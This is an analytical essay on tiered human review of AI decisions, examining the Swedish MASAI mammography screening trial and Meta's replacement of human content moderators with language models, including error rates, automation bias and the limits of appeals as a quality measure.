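A biopsy usually settles whether a woman has breast cancer, so the number of cases counted as missed depends much less on who is judging than it does in legal review. Researchers in Sweden have tested tiered review for breast screening in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a second radiologist reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer found. The paper's own trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used software to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

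### The MASAI trial

The trial enrolled women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, as part of the national screening programme. After a radiographer took a woman's images, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read exams that scored 10. In both groups the second reader could see the first reader's verdict, which is normal practice in the region.

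Radiologists in the AI group also saw the score of every exam. If the score was 8 or higher, they could display marks over the suspicious areas after first looking at the exam without them. The researchers told them to call back any woman whose score was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, so one of the 16 could not.

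Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results on missed cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the detection rates for the full trial of 105,934 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
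| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, the share of cancers that screening finds. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. The AI group's radiologists found 29% more cancers than the control group's, with 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings. Assuming a radiologist reads 50 exams an hour, they estimate that among the first 80,000 women, the AI group's exams took 4.6 months less of one radiologist's time than the control group's.

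Their interim analysis of those women also shows how well the score sorted the exams in the AI group. (Another 306 exams got no score, and radiologists found no cancers in them.)

| Risk score | Exams | Readers per exam | Cancers found | Exams per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,080 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 exams an hour, radiologists spent about 33 minutes per cancer found in the top tier, even with two readers per exam, and about 100 hours per cancer found in the exams that scored 1 to 7. If nobody had read the exams that scored 1 to 7, the AI group's remaining workload would have fallen by another two-thirds, but radiologists would have missed six of the 244 cancers they found.

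Lång and colleagues had a radiologist read every exam, partly because the legal and ethical questions about letting software clear women on its own are unsettled. A radiologist can also act on information the software lacks. In the single-reading tier, about a quarter of the women called back had reported a symptom such as a lump.

### What interval cancers measure

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Because screening had cleared these women, a cancer registry can provide much of the information an audit would, without anyone rereading a sample of mammograms.

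Not every interval cancer is a reviewer's mistake, because some grow quickly after the exam and some don't show up on a mammogram at all (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%). Counting interval cancers also misses some real mistakes, because a slow-growing cancer that a reader overlooks may cause no symptoms before the next screening round finds it.

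All this makes it hard to detect a change in the quality of reading. The control group had about 93 interval cancers. If 31% of them were visible, its radiologists overlooked about 29. A method that caught half of those would reduce interval cancers by only about 16%, which is too small a change to detect reliably in a trial of this size.

The researchers therefore set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Weighing the possible harm against the reading saved, they chose a margin of 20% more interval cancers, or about 19 extra women in a group of this size. The new method would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its interval-cancer rate to the old method's lay below 1.2. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed.

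News reports described this as a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* credited AI with reducing later diagnoses by 12%, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) gave the same figure. The rate was 12% lower, with about 82 interval cancers against 93. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result doesn't rule out that the two methods are equally good. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively.

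The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but roughly two-thirds of it came from extra detection at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more, whether or not fewer cancers appear later. With the control group's interval-cancer rate, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the difference must be cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next round, and some may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm.

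The interim analysis gives some reason to worry about overdiagnosis. The AI group had 60 in situ cancers, compared with 38 in the control group. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The European panel is less worried, because most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small and invasive. The next screening round should help settle this, because there should be fewer cancers left to find if AI mainly finds harmful ones earlier.

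### Tiering or marks?

MASAI removed the second reader from most exams and gave the remaining readers AI scores and marks, so its results reflect the combined effect of both changes.

Tiering clearly saved labour, but it is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found, since a second reader normally finds more. When the researchers planned the trial, their worst case was that single reading would cut detection from 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. The tier counts can't show what effect the marks had, because 238 of the 244 cancers found were in exams that scored 8 or higher, where marks were available.

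Studies that did not use MASAI's tiers suggest that the extra detection comes from the information the AI provides. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without a similar system and were more accurate with it, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (PRAIM) covered 463,094 women in Germany, where the programme requires two radiologists for every exam. Its detection rates were 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. PRAIM did not assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

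A rough calculation suggests that tiering itself caused few cancers to be missed. Suppose a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, as in the meta-analysis. About 15% of the cancers found in MASAI's AI group were in the single-reading tier. If the second reader's extra finds were distributed the same way, dropping that reader from the tier would miss about 0.07 cancers per 1,000. But the extra finds are probably harder cases, and so more likely to have low scores. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10. If the extra finds were similar, the loss would be about 0.24 per 1,000. Both figures are well below the gain of 1.4, but measuring the loss directly would require a trial with a third group, in which scans were tiered but readers saw no scores or marks.

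### One programme, one version

The women in MASAI were aged 40 to 80, with a median of about 54, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. One unit in Malmö read all the exams, which came from a single make of machine, and 12 of its 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 exams a year. Removing the second reader would be riskier at a clinic with less experienced readers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Swedish cancer organisations and the government funded it. One of the researchers heads Norway's screening programme, whose registry has a research agreement with the maker of Transpara.

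The trial used Transpara version 1.7.0, but a newer version was available by the time the final results appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7.0 and 2.1 on past exams. Version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7.0. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

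This is another example of confident errors, since a cancer with a low score goes to the tier with less review. It is also a reason not to judge an update by the errors that reviewers have already caught. The MASAI researchers plan to keep the trial's mammograms to test later versions of the AI, which is much faster than waiting another two years for interval cancers. But these tests can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

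A threshold's calibration can also drift when the software stays the same. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of exams a score of 10, but only 7.2% got that score in the interim analysis. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites and had to reset its threshold because the live exams differed from the earlier test data.

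### Rare targets

Sorting exams into tiers changes how often a reader sees a cancer. In the interim analysis, radiologists found a cancer in one of every 163 exams that Transpara scored. If software had cleared all the exams that scored 1 to 7, readers would have found one in every 39 of the rest. If it had instead sent the 490 highest-scoring exams straight for further tests, readers would have found one in every 363 of the rest. MASAI put every exam that scored 10 on a separate list, which left one cancer in about 1,020 exams for the single readers. At 50 exams an hour, a radiologist reading only the single-reader list would find a cancer about every 20 hours, while one reading only the score-10 list would find one every 17 minutes.

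People are worse at finding things that are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

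*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* sets out one explanation, that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and so never look at the part of the image where the target is. Other researchers argue that someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times presses it again out of habit, before they can stop themselves. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a second chance to answer would help someone who saw the target and pressed the wrong button, but not someone who never looked at it.

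The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of an urban hospital's screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine work than in that session. However, test sessions differ from routine work in other ways, and readers may try harder during a test.

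Lång and colleagues intended to use this effect. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that a score was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was high. Sorting should reduce the total number of missed cancers if most cancers are in the top tier. For example, readers might miss 30 of 100 cancers in an unsorted pile but, after sorting, miss 16% of those in the top tier and 40% of those in the bottom one. (The first two rates come from the laboratory and the third is invented.) With 85 of the cancers in the top tier, as in MASAI, they would miss about 20 in total. But if the software puts only 45 in the top tier, as it does with cancers like those that now become interval cancers, they would miss about 29, almost as many as without sorting.

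### Automation bias

A reader in a tiered system also knows the machine's rating. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists perform when that rating is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The suggested rating was right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

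| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even very experienced radiologists then got fewer than half of the ratings right. The size of this drop in accuracy doesn't apply to clinics, because the study used no real AI system, 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, and no patient depended on the answers.

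*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment with a commercial system, examined the opposite mistake, in which the software fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the system had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to Sánchez, eye-tracking showed that the readers changed how they looked at the images only when the prompts were incorrect.

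The same deference can help when the reader is wrong. In one case from a study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a harmless area as suspicious without AI, and only two did with it. The researchers chose the cases so that AI errors would be common, so the experiment can't show whether the help outweighs the harm in ordinary screening. In MASAI, which is better evidence on that question, the help outweighed the harm.

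Lång and colleagues take MASAI's unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that automation bias did no harm. The rate does suggest that radiologists weren't accepting every alarm, since they called back only 189 of the 490 women with the highest scores, despite the instruction to call back all but the obvious false alarms. But a radiologist who trusts a low score too much misses a cancer, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure, and the eye-tracking study points to that danger. The evidence that this didn't happen often in MASAI is the interval-cancer rate, which has a wide confidence interval.

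Readers may also come to rely on AI more over time. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, the rate in procedures done without AI was 22.4%. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the drop, but the result raises the possibility that a tiered system gradually weakens the skills of the reviewers it depends on.

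### Remedies

Most of the remedies researchers have tested act on the reader, and the results are not encouraging. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that using an eye-tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at did not improve their search. This feedback should have helped if people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon.

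Training has not removed automation bias either. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with errors planted in half of the cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without planted errors. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

Changing what the software displays looks more promising. *The message matters* tested different versions of a system's yes-or-no recommendation in a search for rare cancers, and the version shown affected how many cancers people found. Dratsch has suggested showing the probability behind each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. These are proposals, and showing a probability beside each mark would not alert users to a cancer the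 software hasn't marked.

Another approach is to hide the AI's result from radiologists until they have formed their own opinion. MASAI did this in part. Its radiologists looked at each exam before displaying the AI's marks, but they could already see its score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each exam without seeing the AI's result. Any exam the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This method found more cancers than conventional reading and kept the AI from influencing the first two opinions. But both radiologists still read every exam, so it loses the reduction in workload that tiering is meant to provide.

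Evans and colleagues hid known cancers in the normal workload only to measure misses, but the method could also reduce them. In the laboratory, people missed about half as many targets at 10% prevalence as at 1%. To reach 10% on MASAI's single-reading list, a clinic would have to add about 4,050 known cancers to the 36,815 real exams. Reading the added exams would take 81 hours, compared with the roughly 740 hours that tiering saved. Radiologists who expected more cancers would probably also call back more healthy women, and the clinic would have to test whether they still missed fewer cancers once they knew that most of those on the list were planted. A few dozen hidden cases would be too few to keep anyone alert, but they would give the clinic a rough estimate of how many cancers its single readers miss, without a two-year wait.

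## Content moderation at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to judge whether posts break its rules, and people review some of those judgments. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a post is hateful or merely rude, and there is no equivalent of the biopsy after a mammogram to settle who was right. The volumes are also much larger than in mammography. According to the *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Meta removed 23.8 million posts, comments and similar items from Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and software made 19.3 million of those removals on its own. The Digital Services Act is the EU law that requires large platforms to publish such figures.

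### The path of one post

Suppose a user in Warsaw writes a Facebook post offering pills for sale. It can pass through these tiers:

1. Matching software compares its text, links and pictures with material that Meta has already judged to break the rules. If it finds an exact or near-exact copy, it usually removes the post.
2. A classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a particular rule. If the score is high enough, it removes the post. Otherwise it can leave the post alone, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.
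3. In the review queue, the post joins others that users have reported. Software ranks the queue by how severe the possible violation is, how widely the post may spread and how likely it is to break a rule.
4. A reviewer who reads Polish makes the decision. Reviewers often specialise in a policy area or region, and complex cases can go to more specialised staff.
5. If Meta removes the post, the seller can appeal, and if Meta leaves it up, a user who reported it can. The loser may then be able to go to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear final appeals, or to an independent dispute body.

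Volunteers can also add context to a post, as they do in Community Notes on X, but a note doesn't remove the post or replace this queue.

The share of removals that software makes alone depends on the rule. In the EU figures for early 2025, software made 99% of spam removals and 94% of nudity removals, but only 15% of removals for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. The low figures make sense, because a threat and a joke between friends can use the same words. Judging nudity rarely depends on language, so Meta sends nudity cases to a worldwide pool of about 4,600 reviewers.

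Posts near the bottom of the queue may never get human review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that Meta used likely threat and likely audience to decide which posts to leave without it, and that the company declined to say how many reports no person reviewed. In the EU, users can get a human decision by reporting a post as illegal rather than as a violation of Facebook's rules. Meta says people handled all of these notices, about 654,000 from users in six months, although it applied the first decision to duplicates. The median time to a first action was 9.2 hours.

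### Expected harm and uncertainty

Meta's report lists the three factors that determine a post's rank but gives no formula. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the chance of a violation by the harm per view and the number of further views. The table does this for four invented posts, on the assumption that software removes anything with a score above 95%.

| Post | Chance of a violation | Harm per 1,000 views | Further views | Expected harm |
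|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a dangerous dare | 15% | 10 | 200,000 | 300 |
| Offer of pills | 80% | 5 | 3,000 | 12 |
| Insult between neighbours | 50% | 1 | 400 | 0.2 |
| Reporter's photo of bomb victims | 97% | – | – | Removed automatically |

A reviewer with time for only one post would get the video if posts were ranked by expected harm, and the insult if they were ranked by uncertainty. The reviewer will probably leave the video up, since it has an 85% chance of breaking no rule, but 200,000 people would see it if that decision were wrong. Reviewing the insult would improve the classifier more, because the insult's score is right at the boundary. To improve a classifier in this way, Google has selected advertising examples for experts to label.

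Under either ranking, the reporter's photo doesn't go to a human reviewer. If the score is calibrated, 3% of posts with the same score are wrongly removed, and those errors can reach a reviewer only through an appeal. The queue therefore mainly protects users from harmful posts that stay up, and users have to rely on appeals when harmless posts are removed.

Ranking by audience also puts small languages at a disadvantage. Few people read Estonian, so even a very harmful post in Estonian would rarely outrank a popular post in Spanish. Meta's separate teams for European languages reduce this problem, but in mid-2025 the Estonian team had three people.

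### The replacement of reviewers in 2026

Meta has begun to give language models much of the review work that people did. In May 2025, it said that such models were starting to outperform people in select policy areas (WYSU, 2025). On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms that had supplied moderators.

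According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published the same day, the company would compare a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploy the model only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still write the rules, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and handle reports to the police. The page doesn't say that a person would review appeals against the removal of a single post.

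Three months later the Financial Times reported that the change was much further along. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had taken over half of all human review requests, and Meta aimed to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The models are therefore handling posts that the older software couldn't deal with alone and that would previously have gone to a person.

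Accounts of the Financial Times report disagree about when AI took over half of the requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives the date as 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement in March 2026, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it was only beginning to deploy the new systems after testing them the year before. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) lists coverage of the report from 25 June 2026, so the most likely sequence is testing in 2025, wider deployment from March 2026 and half of all requests by late June. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* describes the target as replacing more than 90% of review employees for some content, but heise and The Decoder both describe it as a share of requests or tasks.

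The effect on jobs is harder to measure. Contract firms lost work first, because Meta didn't renew their contracts. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported that in May Meta was also preparing company-wide job cuts while moving 7,000 employees into AI roles, but those numbers cover far more than moderation. The clearest figures come from the EU filings. Social Media Today reports that Meta had about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year, a fall of 23%.

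Language models may not explain all of that fall. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, and the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar found that the company cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% over that year, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026). With fewer rules to enforce, Meta would need fewer reviewers even without better software. TikTok also reduced its moderators for the EU, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

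### Meta's accuracy claim

Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 1,000 posts and wrongly remove 100. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, the models would correctly remove 1,100 and wrongly remove 87. Precision would rise from 90.9% to 92.7%, a useful but modest gain.

Meta's account of its testing doesn't identify the posts in the test set, the languages they were in or who decided the right answers. Since Meta compares models with its most experienced reviewers, it may have treated those reviewers' decisions as the right answers. In that case, a "mistake" would be a disagreement with an expert. The Redgrave comparison showed how far an expert and ordinary reviewers can differ about the same documents. A model that imitated Meta's experts well would score highly even where outsiders thought the experts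 were wrong.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Decoder reports that they come from tests since March, and that Meta had been using Google's Gemini but had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that in November Meta repeated the two percentages as the results of its "latest tests". Muse Spark may have performed the same as Gemini, or Meta may have reused an old result. A change of model calls for a new test, as does a new version of the mammography software.

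The average also hides large differences between areas. Meta says that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI found more than twice as many violations as people and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% average includes that area, some other areas must have improved by less than 13%, and in some the models may have done worse than people. Meta publicised several other early successes, including detecting 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but it gave no comparable list of areas where people did better.

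Differences between languages could be just as important. Suppose reviewers make 100,000 decisions, 5,000 of them in a small language, and get 5% wrong in every language, for a total of 5,000 mistakes. A model that makes 13% fewer mistakes would make 4,350, but its error rate could be about 3.5% in the large languages and 20% in the small one. Speakers of the small language would then face 1,000 mistakes instead of 250, while the company could correctly report an overall improvement.

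A model's mistakes can also cluster in time. Different reviewers tend to make different mistakes, but a model can repeat the same one on every similar post until someone corrects it. A software fault can have the same effect. Meta reported that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 briefly more than doubled false positives. A quarterly average would hide most of a bad week, even one just before an election.

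### What the staff accounts add

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removed posts they should have left up. One called the change "a mess". Employees also said it had become harder to reach anyone who could fix a difficult case, and that whole teams had disappeared. Second-hand accounts of the Guardian article differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré says some teams kept two-thirds or half of their staff, while Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all'intelligenza artificiale* says some teams shrank by half or two-thirds.

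The employees are well placed to know which teams are gone and which kinds of posts cause trouble. But they can't provide an error rate, because they mostly see cases that went wrong. People who have lost colleagues may also judge the replacement harshly. Their account is compatible with Meta's average, since a system can make fewer mistakes overall and still make more in Turkish or on political satire.

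Key4biz describes some of the cases that worry outside observers. Meta suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, on the eve of the midterm elections, and restricted profiles linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his campaign. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 restrictions in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. However, such a count also grows when the group becomes better known or more users contact it. It doesn't separate decisions by language models from those by people or older software, and nobody can calculate an error rate from it without the total number of decisions.

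In March 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) urged Meta, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, to publish its test results and show how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones. That evidence could help settle the dispute. The co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits, including better moderation in languages that have had little attention and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. For a fair comparison, people who didn't know which decisions came from a model would have to judge a random sample of decisions in each language.

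### Error rates in Meta's reports

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the newest error figures, which are global. It puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, meaning that about one removal in 11 on Facebook and one in 12 or 13 on Instagram was wrong.

Meta has also said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of content. This figure and the precision figure can both be true because this one divides mistakes by everything users post, rather than by the number of removals. Most posts break no rule and stay up, so the percentage would be tiny even if a large share of removals were wrong. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's counts of false positives for the third quarter of 2025 as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

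According to Social Media Today, the EU reports for the first half of 2026 also show that reports of terror-related content on Instagram rose by almost 38% from the previous half-year, while reports of bullying on Facebook fell by about 30%. These numbers can't show whether moderation got better or worse, because reports increase both when more harmful posts stay up and when more users choose to report them.

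The most detailed error rates by language are in the report on the first half of 2025, before the main replacement of reviewers. They are given as automation overturn rates, the share of automatic removals that Meta later reversed. The reviewer numbers cover Facebook and Instagram combined, but the overturn rates cover only Facebook.

| Language | Reviewers | Automatic removals later reversed |
|---|---|---|
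| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Romanian | 84 | 6.0% |
| Danish | 23 | 16.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

Meta also gives an overall overturn rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram, which is lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages. The overall figure probably includes many removals that the language figures leave out, such as fake accounts, which Meta seldom restores. It is therefore a poor guide to how often Meta restores posts in a particular language, such as Italian.

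Meta's reviewers are unevenly distributed across languages. Its list adds up to 7,932 reviewers, but two-thirds of them work in Spanish or Portuguese, which its teams cover worldwide. Poland had about 181,000 monthly Facebook users per Polish-language reviewer, while Germany and Austria together had about 58,000 per German-language reviewer. *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026) summarises a Danish study of eight platforms' reports, which also found that the platforms gave unequal priority to the EU's languages.

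Languages with more reviewers don't tend to have lower overturn rates in this table. German had many more reviewers than Polish and nearly twice the overturn rate. The software may make more mistakes in German, but a reversal usually also requires a user who appeals and someone who can recognise the mistake. A language with few reviewers can therefore have a low overturn rate because nobody corrects the software's errors. Irish, for example, had no reviewers and one of the lowest rates.

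### Why appeals mislead

EU users filed 2.25 million appeals against removals from Facebook in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,034 items, or 35% of the number appealed. The share of all removals that were wrong could differ from 35%, because people who appeal are not a random sample. People who lose personal photos, for example, have more reason to appeal than people who run large numbers of spam accounts.

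An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose Meta removes 10,000 posts and 9% of the removals are wrong. Users appeal one in five of the wrong removals and one in 20 of the correct ones. Reviewers decide appeals correctly 90% of the time.

| | Removals | Appeals | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 900 | 180 | 162 |
| Rightly removed | 9,100 | 455 | 46 |
| Total | 10,000 | 635 | 208 |

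Meta would restore 33% of appealed posts but only 2.1% of all the posts it removed, and neither figure is close to the true error rate of 9%. If appealing became harder and half as many people in each group appealed, the share of removed posts that Meta restored would fall to about 1%, even though its decisions would be no more accurate. About 46 of the restored posts did break the rules, and such mistakes are one reason Meta warns that not every restoration corrects an error.

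The real data contain an even sharper contrast. In the EU report, Meta restored 94% as many cybersecurity posts as users had appealed for, but only 12% as many for hateful conduct. Compared with all removals in each category, however, the share restored was about 2.5% in both. Users appealed against far fewer of the cybersecurity removals, and nearly always successfully. (The shares are approximate because some appeals concern removals from an earlier period.)

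Appeals are also a poor measure of harmful posts that stay up. A user who reported such a post can ask for another review, and Meta removed about 190,000 items after 1.94 million such requests (10%). But a harmful post that nobody reports leads to no appeal, and members of a closed group that shares such posts have little reason to report them.

Outside bodies reverse far more decisions. In the first half of 2025, they ruled on 491 disputed Facebook decisions and reversed 295, or 60%. The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that in a later period, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 61% of Facebook's decisions to leave up reported hate speech. These cases are even less representative, since few people pursue a dispute that far. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*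 reports that the centre rules for the user when a platform fails to send it the content, so some of its reversals involve no judgment about the post.

Despite these flaws, Meta uses appeals to monitor its software. After a launch, it tracks the number of appeals and the share that succeed, and engineers may investigate if either looks abnormal. This can catch a sudden fault that affects many people who know how to complain. It works less well when a fault affects a small group whose members don't appeal, or when appeals go to a system that repeats the original mistake. Heise reports that Meta trained its language models partly on past human decisions in appeals. If such models also decide ordinary appeals, an appeal that upholds the first decision will be weaker evidence that the decision was right.

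### Fewer fresh labels

When reviewers remove a post, they also record the rule it broke, and Meta uses these labels to retrain its classifiers and update its lists of known violations. Before launching a new system, Meta runs it on current posts without letting it act, and reviewers check what it would have done. Ordinary moderation therefore produces training data and test results, and a company that replaces its reviewers loses some of both.

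Suppose human reviewers decide requests to review 100,000 posts a week, and one in 1,000 of the posts uses a new code word for a drug. The reviewers will label 100 examples of the code word a week and reach 1,000 in ten weeks. If models take over a random 90% of the requests, the reviewers will label ten examples a week and need nearly two years to reach 1,000.

In practice the remaining tenth won't be random. If the model has low confidence on posts containing the unfamiliar word and escalates them, reviewers may see most of them and the loss will be small. But if it classifies the word as innocent with high confidence, reviewers may see none of those posts, so no label corrects the model and the next version can repeat the error. Confidence thresholds have the same weakness with novel inputs, but here it also affects what the model learns.

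Language models may need fewer labels than older classifiers. The generative tool in the Redgrave comparison worked from a lawyer's written instructions, and a moderation model can likewise be given a new rule as text. Meta claims that its new systems adapt quickly to code words, emoji and slang. But someone still has to notice when a word changes meaning, and written rules still need interpretation. In March 2026, for example, Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when it came with "content-level threat signals". Decisions made under the previous policy don't establish exactly what the new rule covers, so people have to judge new examples.

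Meta regularly audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers, which is a partial safeguard. These audits can reveal errors that no user reported, but random samples easily miss rare errors, such as those involving a new code word. Aswad and colleagues call for regular audits based on actual performance, with people involved in retraining. The danger of losing fresh labels follows from how the system learns, but no one has yet directly measured how much accuracy, if any, Meta has lost this way.

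Fewer human labels would also make it harder to measure any such loss. Late in 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views, which Meta attributed to changes in reviewers' training and workflows that affected how they labelled the sample. It also said its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. In the next report, the measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta attributed the fall to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. The models may well have helped, but a change in measurement could also have contributed. To separate the two effects, people would have to label random samples from both periods by the same standard.

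## Community Notes on X

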